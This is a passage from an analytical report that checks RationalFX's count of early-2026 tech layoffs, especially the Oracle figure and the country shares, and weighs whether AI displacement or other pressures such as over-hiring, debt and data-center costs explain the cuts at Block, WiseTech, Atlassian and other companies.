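RationalFX published a U.S. share of 76.7%, but the correct figure is 75.8%. The published share would fit a total of about 77,600 layoffs, so RationalFX may have calculated it before adding the last thousand or so.

| Country | Layoffs | Companies behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 59,510 | 54 companies, led by Oracle, Amazon and Block |
| Australia | 4,450 | WiseTech (2,000), Atlassian (1,600), Telstra (650), Envato (200) |
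| Austria | 2,000 | ams OSRAM |
| Sweden | 1,938 | Mainly Ericsson (1,900) |
| Netherlands | 1,700 | ASML |
| India | 1,620 | Six companies, including Flipkart, Ola Electric and HGS |
| Israel | 1,539 | Seven companies in cybersecurity, gaming and AI, not named in the release |
| Singapore | 1,196 | Three companies, including Livspace (1,000) and Crypto.com |

There is good evidence that these figures are based on where companies have their headquarters. RationalFX's 2025 count included cuts at both the "domestic and offshore operations" of American companies, according to the Network World article that Slashdot quotes. Its March 2026 figure for Seattle covered employees "affected worldwide", according to The Manila Times. Its February list put 60 layoffs in the British Virgin Islands, where many companies register but few tech workers live.

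Business Today put Oracle's layoffs at around 30,000 worldwide, with roughly 12,000 in India. RationalFX's total for all of India is 1,620, so it cannot include them. If the same proportion of RationalFX's lower Oracle figure was in India, about 10,100 of the layoffs RationalFX counted as American happened there. Counting them in India would reduce the U.S. share to about 63% and make India second, with about 11,700. Amazon's cuts outside the United States would lower the U.S. share further, but RationalFX's release does not show how many there were.

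TechRadar therefore misread the data when it wrote that around three quarters of the cuts "occurred in the US alone". The figures for smaller countries have the same problem. RationalFX attributed all 2,000 cuts at ams OSRAM to Austria, but Eurofound puts about half of them in Asia, and the European sites it names are all in Germany. About 1,500 of ASML's 1,700 cuts are in the Netherlands, according to Eurofound, and ASML said some of the others were in the United States.

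A company's home country can be unclear. RationalFX treated Livspace as a Singaporean company, while Business Today called it "Bengaluru-based". Counting its 1,000 layoffs under India instead would leave Singapore with 196. India's total may include people who lost their jobs for reasons other than restructuring, such as the roughly 300 employees the online retailer Flipkart asked to leave as part of its annual performance reviews.

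RationalFX linked every Australian layoff to AI, and Australia accounts for 36% of the AI-linked layoffs outside Oracle but only 5.7% of all layoffs in the tally. Singapore comes close to having every layoff linked to AI, although RationalFX called Australia's pattern "not replicated in any other country". RationalFX had already linked Livspace's 1,000 layoffs to AI, and Crypto.com tied its own cuts to AI. Crypto.com probably accounts for the 180 layoffs that RationalFX added to Singapore's total after early March, which would leave only 16 Singaporean layoffs without an AI link. With so few companies in each country, these percentages are weak evidence of how far AI had affected work there.

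The U.S. share also depends heavily on which large company has just announced cuts. It was 80% in mid-February, after Amazon's announcement, and 68% in early March. Oracle's cuts then raised it again; without them, the April share would have been 64.3%. Cognizant, which is based in New Jersey, could distort later counts in the same way. Compare the Cloud reported that Cognizant's 15,000 cuts would fall mostly on workers in India.

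## Oracle's cuts: the number and the reason

Oracle accounts for 67% of the AI-linked cuts in RationalFX's tally, but it did not announce how many people it laid off. RationalFX's figure of 25,254 for Oracle probably combines an investment bank's estimate with an old notice from California. Oracle sells databases, business software and cloud computing, and it has borrowed heavily to build data centers for AI customers.

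### The layoffs of March 31

Bloomberg reported on March 5, 2026, that Oracle was planning to cut thousands of jobs, some in roles it expected AI to make redundant, according to The Next Web's *Oracle is cutting up to 30,000 employees to pay for AI data* (2026). Oracle neither confirmed nor denied the plan on its earnings call five days later.

At about 6 a.m. on March 31, Oracle emailed employees in the United States, India, Canada, Mexico and other countries under the name "Oracle Leadership". It told them that it had eliminated their roles "as part of a broader organizational change" and that this was their last working day, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Neither managers nor human resources had warned them, and Oracle cut off their access to its systems almost at once.

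Oracle declined to comment on the layoffs, according to *Oracle begins layoffs affecting thousands, CNBC reports* (2026), a Reuters report published by RTÉ. CRN's *Oracle Layoffs Hit Sales, Engineering, Security* (2026) reported that the cuts appeared to include engineers, managers and directors in security, sales and the NetSuite business software division. Employees posting online described cuts of at least 30% in some units, The Next Web reported.

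The only official numbers come from WARN notices, which cover a small part of the total. The California figures below come from California WARN's *Oracle America*, the Washington figure from RTÉ, and the New York figure from US WARN layoff notices' *Oracle America*.

| Location | Workers | Effective date |
|---|---|---|
| Washington state (Seattle and remote) | 491 | June 1, 2026 |
| Redwood City, California | 310 | June 1, 2026 |
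| Santa Clara, California | 184 | June 1, 2026 |
| Pleasanton, California | 158 | June 1, 2026 |
| Santa Monica, California | 50 | June 1, 2026 |
| Westchester County, New York | 62 | July 1, 2026 |

Other compilers give slightly different numbers for the same notices. US WARN layoff notices lists 475 workers for Washington, and People Matters' *Oracle to lay off 710 employees across California sites by June* (2026) counts eight more for California than the table. WARN Firehose's *Oracle Layoffs* includes Missouri among the states where Oracle has filed notices, but gives no date or number of workers.

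The notices in the table cover 1,255 workers, about 5% of the 25,254. That does not show that RationalFX's figure is too high, because WARN notices do not cover workers abroad and American employers do not have to file one for every small group of layoffs.

### Where the figure of 25,254 came from

On the day of the emails, the investment bank TD Cowen expected Oracle to cut between 20,000 and 30,000 jobs. The Next Web described this as roughly 18% of a workforce of 162,000, but that percentage fits only the top of the range. The midpoint, 25,000, is about 15%.

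At least part of the estimate predates the layoffs. TD Cowen suggested in February that Oracle might lay off as many as 30,000 people, according to Channel Dive (2026), so the bank's figure can't be a count of those who received emails on March 31.

Layoff trackers then had to choose a figure within the range. InterviewPal, a job search site with its own tracker, entered 25,000 for March 31 in *Oracle Layoffs* (2026). Layoffs.fyi seems to have chosen 30,000. RTÉ reported Layoffs.fyi's total for the year as about 40,480 on March 31, and TechRadar later reported the tracker's first-quarter total as 70,474, a difference of 29,994. In late April, eWeek's *Tech Sector Cuts 45,800 Jobs in March, Its Worst Month in Two* (2026), which used Layoffs.fyi's data, also put Oracle's cuts at about 30,000.

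The remaining 254 in RationalFX's figure matches an entry dated January 20, 2026, in InterviewPal's *Tech Layoffs Tracker* (2026). The entry links to People Matters, a human resources magazine, whose *Oracle plans to cut over 250 jobs in Bay Area in latest* cited local media in reporting that Oracle was eliminating 187 jobs in Redwood City, 36 in Pleasanton and 31 in Santa Clara. Storyboard18's *Oracle to cut over 250 jobs in Bay Area as cloud and* repeated the numbers and credited "an Open Tools report". Neither article gave the date of the notices.

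*Oracle Cuts Over 200 Jobs In California As Earnings Release Nears* (Shanthi M, 2025) had already reported these layoffs on September 5, 2025, with the same three numbers for the same three cities and an effective date of November 3. LayoffTracker, which copies state records, dates all three notices September 2, 2025. *US WARN layoff notices* lists no Oracle notice in any state between October 2, 2025, and March 31, 2026, so Oracle does not seem to have filed a second set in January.

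RationalFX probably picked up the January reports, directly or through a tracker, and later added 25,000. Its February top ten, published in IT Edge News' *Amazon accounts for over half of 2026's global tech layoffs* (2026), does not include Oracle, but the smallest entry is 677, so the 254 may already have been in the total, as it was by March.

RationalFX's April release gives no source for the Oracle figure, so this account of its origin is an inference. The evidence is good, because the figure rose by exactly 25,000 between March and April and both components appear as separate entries in another tracker. If the inference is right, the 254 workers do not belong in a count of 2026 layoffs. TD Cowen's range also allows for an error of 5,000 in either direction, so the last three digits make the figure look far more exact than it is.

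TradingPlatforms was still using 25,254 in an analysis dated June 26, according to HR Dive. Oracle had published its annual report four days earlier.

### What the headcount shows

Oracle had about 162,000 full-time employees in May 2025. It had about 141,000 on May 31, 2026, the last day of its fiscal year, according to Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report that American companies file with the securities regulator. Several outlets reported the difference as 21,000 layoffs. It is a net change, and the number of layoffs could be higher or lower:

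layoffs = 21,000 + people hired − people who left for other reasons

The 21,000 drop in headcount in Oracle's annual report fits different numbers of layoffs in March. If Oracle hired 7,000 more people than it lost through resignations and retirements, counting people who joined through acquisitions as hires, it laid off 28,000 during the fiscal year, perhaps 25,000 of them in March. If resignations and retirements exceeded hiring by 5,000, it laid off 16,000, perhaps 13,000 of them in March.

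The 3,000 in this example is a realistic minimum for the earlier cuts. Eurofound (2025) recorded a plan, announced in September 2025, to cut more than 3,000 Oracle jobs worldwide, including 404 in Romania. Oracle had also made cuts in August, which a former employee thought might number in the thousands worldwide, according to CRN's *Oracle Layoffs Hit Employees With OCI, Media Services, Sovereign Cloud*. These layoffs fall within the same fiscal year as the March round, so they account for part of the drop of 21,000.

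Oracle counted its staff on May 31, and most of the American notices took effect on June 1. Workers who lost their access on March 31 may therefore still have been employees on the day of the count. If Oracle included them in the 141,000, the annual report understates the effect of the March layoffs.

Oracle's restructuring costs do not establish how many people it cut, either. The company had recorded $982 million by the end of February, The Next Web reported, and spent $1.84 billion on severance and other exit costs over the full fiscal year, up from $374 million the year before, according to TechRepublic's *Oracle Cuts 21,000 Jobs as It Rebuilds Around AI* (2026). That leaves about $860 million for March through May, or roughly $34,000 each for 25,000 people or $57,000 each for 15,000. Both averages are plausible for a workforce that is mostly outside the United States.

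The $982 million is surprisingly large, since it would come to more than $300,000 each for 3,000 people. Oracle may have cut many more jobs in 2025 than Eurofound recorded, or it may have booked some of the cost of the March layoffs in advance. In the first case, the March round would account for less of the 21,000.

Of the employees who remained in May 2026, about 49,000 worked in the United States and 92,000 abroad. A net loss in the same proportions would mean about 7,300 fewer jobs in the United States and 13,700 fewer elsewhere. This estimate is rough because Oracle may have cut more deeply in some countries than in others. eWeek put the layoffs in India alone at around 12,000. But Oracle wrote in its annual report that, "to manage expenses", it hires in countries where expertise costs less. That hiring could have shifted more of the net loss to the United States.

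The estimate implies that Oracle had about 56,000 American employees in May 2025. RationalFX attributed all 25,254 layoffs to the United States. If that were correct, Oracle would have dismissed about 45% of its American workforce.

### Cutting staff to pay for data centers

Oracle's capital spending was $55.7 billion in fiscal 2026, according to TechSpot's *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs, admits AI reducing workforce* (2026). TD Cowen estimated that its planned AI infrastructure would cost $156 billion. Oracle's profits could not cover this spending. Its net income rose 95% to $6.13 billion in the second quarter of fiscal 2026, Oman Observer reported, but four quarters like that would total less than half of the year's capital spending. Profit is not the same as cash flow, but a gap this wide helps explain why Oracle needed outside money.

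In February Oracle announced plans to raise up to $50 billion, and within days had raised $30 billion from bonds and preferred stock that converts into ordinary shares, according to The Stack's *Oracle slashes tens of thousands of jobs*. The Next Web wrote that several American banks had reportedly raised their lending costs or pulled back from financing some of Oracle's data centers. On the day of the layoffs, Oracle's shares were down about 29% for the year, even after rising more than 5% that afternoon.

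Oracle warned in its annual report that data centers might require large payments before they brought in matching revenue. This could force the company to seek more outside financing or to "reduce, delay or reprioritize other investments". The passage describes a risk and does not mention staff, but it shows that Oracle considered a cash shortage a real possibility.

TD Cowen estimated that the layoffs would free up $8 billion to $10 billion in cash flow. That equals 14% to 18% of Oracle's capital spending in fiscal 2026, so the savings could help pay for the data centers but would fall far short of covering them. The Next Web therefore put it too strongly when it described Oracle as cutting staff "to close the gap."

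TD Cowen's estimate of $8 billion to $10 billion in savings may also be too high if it refers to a single year. Spread over 25,000 jobs, it comes to $320,000 to $400,000 per job. Some American engineers cost that much, but the average for a workforce with so many people in India would be well below it. The estimate may cover several years or include other savings.

Trackers' counts of 25,000 or 30,000 cannot confirm TD Cowen's forecast of up to 30,000 cuts, because the trackers appear to have taken their Oracle numbers from the same bank. This weakens the forecast as evidence for the financial explanation, even though TD Cowen made it weeks before the layoffs. The drop in headcount is better evidence because it comes from Oracle, and it shows that the company shrank a great deal while its spending on data centers was soaring.

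Oracle did not publicly say that it was cutting staff to pay for data centers. The closest it came was a statement to the BBC, quoted by TechRepublic, that as its cloud and AI businesses grew it would "continually balance our resources and restructure our development group". That could describe moving money from salaries to data centers or replacing one kind of engineer with another.

### Oracle's statements that AI reduced its workforce

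Oracle's annual report is the best evidence that AI displaced workers there. In a passage on the risks of restructuring, Oracle wrote that it was adjusting its workforce because of management changes, product changes, "performance issues, changes in strategies, acquisitions" and other considerations. It added in a separate sentence that the adoption and deployment of AI across its operations "have resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce".

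Risk sections usually describe things that could happen, but Oracle's stated that AI had already led to job cuts. Oracle did not give a number, a date or a type of job, and it did not rank AI above the other causes. The sentence would be true whether AI had led Oracle to cut 200 jobs or 20,000.

Oracle's phrase "adoption and deployment" could cover replacement, but it could also cover a reorganization after AI tools were introduced, or cuts that managers made because they expected the tools to save work. Some reporters took it to mean replacement. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle lays off 21,000 employees in just 12 months due to AI* (2026) reported that Oracle had explicitly stated that AI "directly replaced numerous roles", though Oracle had not used those words.

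Oracle had been more specific in its March earnings report. According to Particle's *State Filings Show Oracle Cutting About 700 California Jobs*, the company said that AI code generation let it build more software with fewer people and that this was driving the restructuring of its teams. Co-chief executive Mike Sicilia also discussed AI coding tools on the March 10 earnings call. Stiffler (2026), in *Oracle cuts 491 jobs in Washington state as it embraces AI-led engineering*, took those comments to mean that the job cuts resulted partly from greater efficiency from AI.

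The layoffs in Redwood City fit that explanation fairly well, because software developers and development managers held a large share of the jobs eliminated there. But developers are also expensive, so a company that needed cash would have reason to cut them whether or not AI could do their work. More than 85 of the Californians Oracle laid off in August 2025 were software developers, and Bloomberg attributed some of the cuts in that round to poor performance, CRN reported. Coding tools also cannot directly explain the cuts to sales jobs.

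Bloomberg's March 5 report also raises the possibility that Oracle cut roles it expected AI to make redundant. In that case, AI was a reason for the cuts but had not yet taken over the work. A tracker relying on Oracle's statements could not distinguish these cuts from ones where a coding tool was already doing a developer's job.

Oman Observer printed a text in which TradingPlatforms denied that AI was replacing Oracle's workers at scale, but also described automation as "replacing a wide range of administrative, support, and technical functions" at the company. TradingPlatforms did not estimate how many jobs automation had replaced.

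The financial explanation accounts better for the size and breadth of the March layoffs, which hit sales as well as engineering while Oracle was rushing to raise money. Displacement probably accounts for some of the cuts in software development, given what Oracle told investors and regulators. The two causes could also have combined, if coding tools made it easier for Oracle to do without developers whose salaries it wanted to save. RationalFX's description of the cuts as "entirely AI-driven" excludes the management changes, product changes and poor performance that Oracle listed in its annual report.

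## The view that AI had taken over the work

Oracle gave several reasons for cutting jobs, while Block emphasized AI. On February 26, 2026, Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that the company would shrink from more than 10,000 people to just under 6,000, saying that AI let a much smaller staff run it. WiseTech and Livspace also said that AI was doing work their employees used to do. Atlassian and Pinterest wrote mainly about moving money or staff toward AI, and Telstra denied that AI was replacing anyone.

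### Block

Dorsey wrote in Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* that "intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company". Dorsey argued that a smaller team using these tools could do more and do it better, and predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year. Dorsey told staff in a note, also posted online as @jack, that Block was not cutting jobs "because we're in trouble". Block's accounts support that claim. Gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of what a company sells, rose 17% to $10.36 billion in 2025, and operating income was $1.71 billion.

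One of the main tools was goose, an AI agent (software that carries out tasks with little supervision) that Block had built on top of large language models. Estrada (2026), in *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*, reported that goose drafted emails and automated workflows, and that Block had used it for about 18 months. Amrita Ahuja, the chief financial officer, gave the example of a model for judging financial risk, which used to take a full quarter to build and took a fraction of that time with the new tools.

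Dorsey and other executives also tried AI tools over the holidays in late 2025, and Dorsey then worked out the "minimal number of people" Block needed, according to Fortune (2026). The magazine named Anthropic's Opus 4.6 as one of the models that impressed them. Anthropic did not release that model until February, so the executives must have started with an earlier one. Block had at most a few weeks' experience with Opus 4.6 when it announced the layoffs.

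According to Futurism, one former employee, a machine learning engineer, described AI gradually taking over the job and recalled thinking, "I'm not doing that much of the work anymore, am I?"

The main objection is that Block had hired too many people. Its workforce grew from 3,900 in December 2019 to 12,500 three years later, and in November 2023 Block set a limit of 12,000, according to The Decoder's *Block cuts nearly half its workforce as Dorsey credits AI*. Dorsey conceded that Block had over-hired during the pandemic, partly by building separate organizations for Square and Cash App, but said the company had corrected this in 2024. He also said the objection ignored Block's expansion into lending, banking and installment payments.

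Ahuja answered the same objection with figures for gross profit per employee. The figure was about $500,000 in 2019 and stayed there while Block grew, then rose to $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025. Ahuja expected it to reach about $2 million in 2026.

Most of that last increase comes from the layoffs. Block forecast gross profit of $12.2 billion for 2026, which is $1.22 million per employee with 10,000 employees and $2.03 million with 6,000. A company with thousands of surplus employees could produce the same increase by dismissing them, whether or not it used AI. The rise to $750,000 is also weak evidence that goose made employees more productive, because Block began using it only around September 2024.

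Over-hiring may not explain everything, however. Block was planning to earn about six times its 2019 gross profit with roughly one and a half times the staff, so it was doing more than returning to its old staffing level. Lending and payments can grow without many extra workers, which makes it hard to tell how much of the difference between profit growth and staff growth is due to AI.

Ahuja also reported that productivity per engineer had risen 40% since September. If so, Block could have maintained its output with 29% fewer engineers. That would account for much of a cut of about 40%, but only among engineers.

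Block's statements suggest that it cut some jobs before AI could do all the work. Dorsey wrote that the alternative was to cut gradually, over months or years, "as this shift plays out". Ahuja acknowledged that the remaining employees would have more to do in the near term, which is hard to reconcile with AI already doing the work of 4,000 people. Dorsey accepted that Block might have misjudged some roles.

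When Block cut 931 jobs in 2025, Dorsey said it was not "replacing folks with AI", according to Benzinga's *Jack Dorsey Says Block Not 'Replacing Folks With AI'*. That makes it somewhat more credible when he blamed AI for the 2026 layoffs. But Block was already looking for savings before the big layoff. *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) reported that in early February the company was telling hundreds of employees they might lose their jobs, as part of an efficiency push that could affect up to 10% of staff.

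### WiseTech and Livspace

WiseTech announced its cuts on February 25, the day before Block. It expected to eliminate about 2,000 roles by the end of its 2027 fiscal year, starting with product development and customer service teams, which it would reduce by up to 50%. Chief executive Zubin Appoo said in WiseTech Global's *WTC reaffirms FY26 guidance & accelerates AI transformation* (2026) that "the era of manually writing code as the core act of engineering is over". AAP reported that the company would focus on roles where it had seen AI dramatically improve efficiency.

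WiseTech's announcement also supports a more ordinary explanation, that the company was cutting costs after an acquisition. It had bought e2open, an American supply chain software firm, in August 2025 and borrowed $2.4 billion, mainly to pay for it. Its net debt was 3.2 times its annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, and it wanted to reduce that ratio to below 2 by August 2028. WiseTech had more than 3,600 employees before the purchase, according to The Nightly, and the cuts included e2open's teams. The company described the cuts as a continuation of an existing efficiency program as well as part of its shift to AI.

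Appoo denied that the products would suffer, arguing that AI agents would more than make up for the lost human capacity. But many of the AI benefits WiseTech described were still expectations, and it planned to make the cuts in phases. RationalFX counted all 2,000 cuts in the first quarter of 2026, so its tally probably includes people whose work AI had not yet taken over.

Livspace, a home design company, said more directly that AI had replaced tasks. When it announced its layoffs in February, it said it had deployed AI agents to handle several tasks that employees used to do manually. It had tested and introduced the agents over six months, according to Entrackr's *Livspace lays off 1,000 employees amid co-founder exit and AI shift*. Sharma (2026) reported that the agents produced 3D renderings and mood boards, which are collages of ideas for a room.

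Livspace may also have needed to save money. Entrackr noted that the company had raised no outside funding for four years and had no clear path to profitability. People Matters reported that a company spokesperson called the layoffs a "strategic reallocation of resources" rather than a reactive cost cut. But *Livspace Sacks 1,000 Employees As Company Focuses On AI* (Nair, 2026) cites a report by the news site Moneycontrol that lower costs were one of the aims.

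The size of the cut is uncertain too. Livspace said it affected 12% of employees, while Moneycontrol reported that it could be as high as 25%. At a company of 7,000 to 8,000 employees, 25% would mean 1,750 to 2,000 layoffs, which would be harder to attribute to six months of automation.

### Atlassian, Pinterest, Telstra and Crypto.com

Atlassian cut about 1,600 jobs in March to "self-fund further investment in AI and enterprise sales". In a message to staff, Atlassian (2026) denied that its approach was to replace people with AI. But it said it would be "disingenuous" to pretend that AI did not change the skills it needed or the number of roles in certain areas, which it did not name. More than 900 of the jobs were in software research and development, according to Tech Newsday's *Atlassian cuts 10% of workforce as company restructures around AI* (2026).

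Atlassian's chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, had previously argued that the company would employ more engineers in five years because creating technology was "not output-bound". The Next Web's *Atlassian is cutting 1,600 jobs and replacing its CTO* (2026) contrasted that with the layoffs. It also reported that Atlassian's shares had lost more than half their value since January, as investors feared that AI agents would make conventional business software obsolete. AI could have contributed to the cuts by frightening shareholders, even if it had taken over no work at the company. Atlassian said it was trying to reach sustained profitability sooner, which fits that explanation.

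In the January filing that Interactive Brokers quoted, the social media company Pinterest said it was "reallocating resources to AI-focused roles" and to teams that promote the use of AI. Pinterest did not claim that AI was doing its employees' work. It planned to cut less than 15% of its staff, or fewer than 780 people. Singh (2026) noted in *Pinterest cuts up to 15% jobs to redirect resources to AI* that the company was competing with TikTok and Meta for advertising. Its shares fell nearly 10% after the announcement, which PPC Land (2026) interpreted as doubt that automation alone could solve the problem of competing for advertising.

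Telstra contradicted RationalFX, with a spokesperson saying the company had not proposed that AI replace any of the roles, according to Information Age. Some of the work would go to the Indian technology firm Infosys, and some roles in Telstra's joint venture with Accenture would move to India. Telstra expected to need 442 fewer roles in its enterprise division, and the joint venture planned to cut 209. The total, 651, is probably the source of RationalFX's 650. Removing these roles from the AI count would lower the AI share of the tally only from 47.9% to 47.1%.

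Crypto.com, a cryptocurrency exchange, cut about 12% of its staff in March. In a release that ITEdgeNews printed, TradingPlatforms wrote that the company had explicitly tied the cuts to "enterprise-wide AI integration". That phrase does not identify any work that AI had taken over, and TradingPlatforms also mentioned market pressure on crypto companies generally. Crypto.com's cuts are therefore weaker evidence of displacement than Livspace's.

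### Why displacement would appear first in tech

Block, WiseTech and Livspace account for 7,000 layoffs, or 18.6% of the AI-linked cuts in the tally. Oracle, which also credited AI coding tools, would add an unknown number. The case for wider displacement depends less on company statements than on a general argument:

1. AI is better at writing code and answering customers' questions than at most other office work. A programmer can run generated code to see whether it works, and many support questions are repetitive.
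2. Technology companies employ many people to do this work. They also tend to adopt new tools early, and some, like Block, build their own.
3. If AI can replace office workers, the first losses should therefore appear at technology companies, among developers and support staff.
4. Some of the largest AI-linked cuts in early 2026 fell on those workers.

WiseTech fits this argument best, because its cuts started with product development and customer service. Most of Atlassian's cuts were in research and development, and Oracle eliminated many developer jobs in Redwood City. Livspace fits less well, since its cuts also covered sales, operations and marketing.

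The third step is the most doubtful. If AI lets 50 developers do the work of 100, a company can dismiss 50 of them or keep all 100 and build twice as much. In his earlier prediction, Cannon-Brookes assumed that companies would want more software. WiseTech expected AI to increase its capacity even as the company halved some teams. Whether better tools displace developers therefore depends on how much more software customers will pay for, as well as on what AI can do.

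The pattern in the fourth step has other explanations. A company might cut developers because they are expensive, as at Oracle, or because it is undoing its pandemic hiring.

### Whether companies under-report AI's role

TechRadar suggested that RationalFX's AI count could be too low if companies hide AI's role behind words like "efficiency". Estrada also wrote that some companies had played down the link between their layoffs and AI. Companies might do so to avoid a public backlash or to reassure their remaining employees.

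A company's denial does not rule out AI as a cause of job losses, as Telstra's case shows. Its chief executive, Vicki Brady, told investors in May 2025 that the company would probably have a smaller workforce by 2030, partly because of AI. Two months later, Telstra proposed about 550 job cuts and said they were "not a result of our adoption of AI", Information Age reported. In 2026 it again denied that AI was the cause, but said its partnerships would let it use other companies' AI. If Infosys used AI to do Telstra's former work with fewer people, Telstra could truthfully say that it had not replaced anyone with AI, and a tracker would miss the displacement.

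There is no evidence that this happened at Infosys. A company's silence about AI is not evidence that AI replaced its workers, because a company that had replaced no one would also have nothing to report. Under-reporting makes RationalFX's figure less certain, but it gives no reason to prefer a particular higher number. The under-reporting could be large only if AI had a hidden role in the layoffs at big employers such as Amazon.

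### Forecasts of much larger losses

Some AI executives expected AI to displace far more workers than the tally could show. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10% to 20% within one to five years. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, predicted widespread displacement of white-collar workers within a year to 18 months. The former presidential candidate Andrew Yang and JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, agreed with Suleyman, according to Fortune (2026).

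| Forecaster | Made or reported | Prediction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs | Between May 2026 and May 2030 |
| Suleyman | February 2026 | Widespread displacement of white-collar workers | About February to August 2027 |
| Dorsey | February 2026 | Most companies make changes similar to Block's | February 2027 |

The layoffs of early 2026 cannot confirm these forecasts, because even Amodei's earliest date fell after the tally ended. The forecasts are about future systems, so they are not evidence that AI had already taken over the work at Block or Oracle. Amodei and Suleyman also work for companies that sell AI, though that does not make them wrong.

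A layoff count is also a poor test of Amodei's forecast, because companies can eliminate entry-level jobs by hiring fewer graduates. Sherman reported that analysts believed AI was already reducing the need for entry-level operational jobs. However, Atlassian said graduates were among the employees it had tried to keep.

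## The view that AI was an excuse

Block, WiseTech and Livspace all had other reasons to cut staff, and skeptics think such reasons usually mattered more than AI. One skeptic is Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer at the IT services company Cognizant, who voiced doubts in the Nikkei Asia article. He did not know whether the cuts were "directly related to actual productivity gains", according to Tom's Hardware's *Tech industry lays off nearly 80,000 employees* (2026). He said AI sometimes "becomes the scapegoat from a financial perspective", such as when a company has hired too many people.

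Hodjat still expected AI to eliminate jobs. He said that companies would see real productivity gains in another six months to a year and that the transition would "be painful for all of us". He did not expect layoffs at Cognizant, though the company was soon planning thousands, according to Outlook Business' *Cognizant Plans 4,000 Job Cuts as AI Slows IT Demand* (2026).

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said at a summit in India in February that there was "some AI washing where people are blaming AI for layoffs" they would have made anyway, and also "some real displacement by AI of different kinds of jobs". He did not know the proportions but expected displacement to increase over time, according to Capacity (2026). He also predicted that AI would create new kinds of jobs.

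Supporters of the excuse view often quote only the first half of Altman's remark. Its value as evidence is also limited because Altman can't have been judging the cuts that make up most of RationalFX's AI-linked count. Rogelberg (2026) first reported the remark in *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud* on February 19, a week before Block announced its layoffs and almost six weeks before Oracle's emails.

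### What AI washing means

According to Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it ‘AI Washing’?*, the term "AI washing" was modeled on "greenwashing" and originally described companies that falsely claimed to use AI. People later applied it to companies that blamed AI for job cuts and other unpopular decisions.

The newer meaning of "AI washing" has two versions. Altman used the term for layoffs that would have happened without AI. *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate*, by the market research firm Forrester, defines it as "attributing financially motivated cuts to future AI implementation." Fortune (2026) used it both for layoffs with causes unrelated to AI and for layoffs made too early, in the hope that AI would save work.

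Suppose a company dismisses 100 support workers because it expects a chatbot to be ready next year. Fortune's usage would include these layoffs, but Altman's would not, because the company would have kept the workers if chatbots did not exist. Evidence that a company had no working AI therefore rules out displacement, but does not show that the layoffs would have happened anyway.

### Pandemic hiring at Block and Amazon

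Skeptics mention over-hiring more than any other alternative cause. The table compares staff numbers at Block and Amazon before and after the pandemic boom. Block's figures come from the annual reports of Block and, under its earlier name, Square (2020). The exception is the 2022 figure, which an X user posted. Amazon's figures come from Stock Analysis' *Amazon.com, Inc. (AMZN)* and, for 2025, Miami Herald's *How many employees does Amazon have in 2026?* (2026).

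| | Block | Amazon, including warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | 3,835 | 798,000 |
| December 2022 | about 12,500 | 1,541,000 |
| December 2025 | 10,205 | 1,576,000 |
| Layoffs announced in early 2026 | about 4,000 | 16,000 |

An X user argued that Block was "unwinding less than half" of a hiring binge, according to Zee Business' *Amid AI-linked Block layoffs, Jack Dorsey on why headcount grew explosively*. Block had added nearly 8,700 people in three years and was cutting about 4,000, so "less than half" is correct.

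But Block was no longer overstaffed by the standard of its 2019 gross profit per employee. At that level, its 2025 gross profit would have supported more than 20,000 people, twice as many as it had.

Malik (2026) compared Block with its competitor PayPal, which earned $5.2 billion in 2025 with about 23,800 employees. That is about $218,000 in net income per employee, compared with $127,000 at Block. To match PayPal, Block would have needed to earn its $1.3 billion with roughly 6,000 people, almost exactly the size Dorsey chose. One year's net income is a crude measure, but the comparison shows that someone could have arrived at Dorsey's number without considering AI.

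Amazon's total headcount is much weaker evidence of over-hiring, because the layoffs fell on corporate staff. The workforce nearly doubled between 2019 and 2022, but much of that growth must have been in warehouses and delivery, since Amazon has only about 350,000 corporate employees. Five big technology companies together added nearly a million employees during the pandemic, but that figure has the same problem because Amazon accounts for 743,000 of them.

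Amazon's own explanation is better evidence. McGraw Hill's *Amazon Layoffs* (2026) reports that when Amazon cut 16,000 jobs in January 2026, its head of human resources, Beth Galetti, told employees that the company was "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy". Those cuts and the 14,000 announced in October came to about 9% of corporate staff. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) had described the October round as partly a correction of pandemic over-hiring and partly a result of adopting AI. Amazon had also cut 27,000 jobs in 2023, Fortune (2025) reported, when AI was a much less likely cause.

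Amazon's example supports the skeptics by showing that a large technology company could cut 16,000 jobs mostly for management reasons. But RationalFX did not link those cuts to AI, so they are no reason to reduce its figure of 37,638.

### Other pressures on the AI-linked companies

Six of the companies that RationalFX linked to AI faced pressures that could have led to layoffs without it.

| Company | AI-linked cuts | Other pressure |
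|---|---|---|
| Block | 4,000 | Rapid hiring during the pandemic |
| WiseTech | 2,000 | Debt from buying e2open |
| Atlassian | 1,600 | A falling share price and a push to reach profitability sooner |
| Livspace | 1,000 | No outside funding in four years |
| Pinterest | 675 | Competition for advertising |
| Telstra | 650 | A plan to move work to Infosys and to India |

These six companies account for 9,925 cuts, or 80% of the AI-linked cuts outside Oracle. AI was an excuse for at most that many of their cuts, and possibly fewer, since a company can be in debt and also have AI that does its employees' work. Telstra, one of the six, did not use AI as an excuse. It denied that AI was replacing anyone, so if its cuts were wrongly linked to AI, RationalFX made the mistake.

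The argument depends more on Oracle than on all the other companies combined. If Oracle cut staff to pay for data centers, its layoffs were not AI washing in Altman's sense, because without AI it would not have needed the money. The excuse view would then explain at most a third of the AI-linked layoffs. It could explain most of them only if Oracle's cuts resulted largely from the management changes, product changes and poor performance mentioned in its annual report.

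The claim that most cuts had other causes is easier to defend for all 78,557 layoffs. RationalFX found no AI link for 40,919 of them. Weak markets explain some of these fairly well, such as Ericsson's cuts amid slow 5G spending and ams OSRAM's amid a shrinking market for halogen lamps. Adding the 9,925 cuts in the table would raise the share with a plausible cause other than AI to 65%, though AI may have had an unreported role in some of them.

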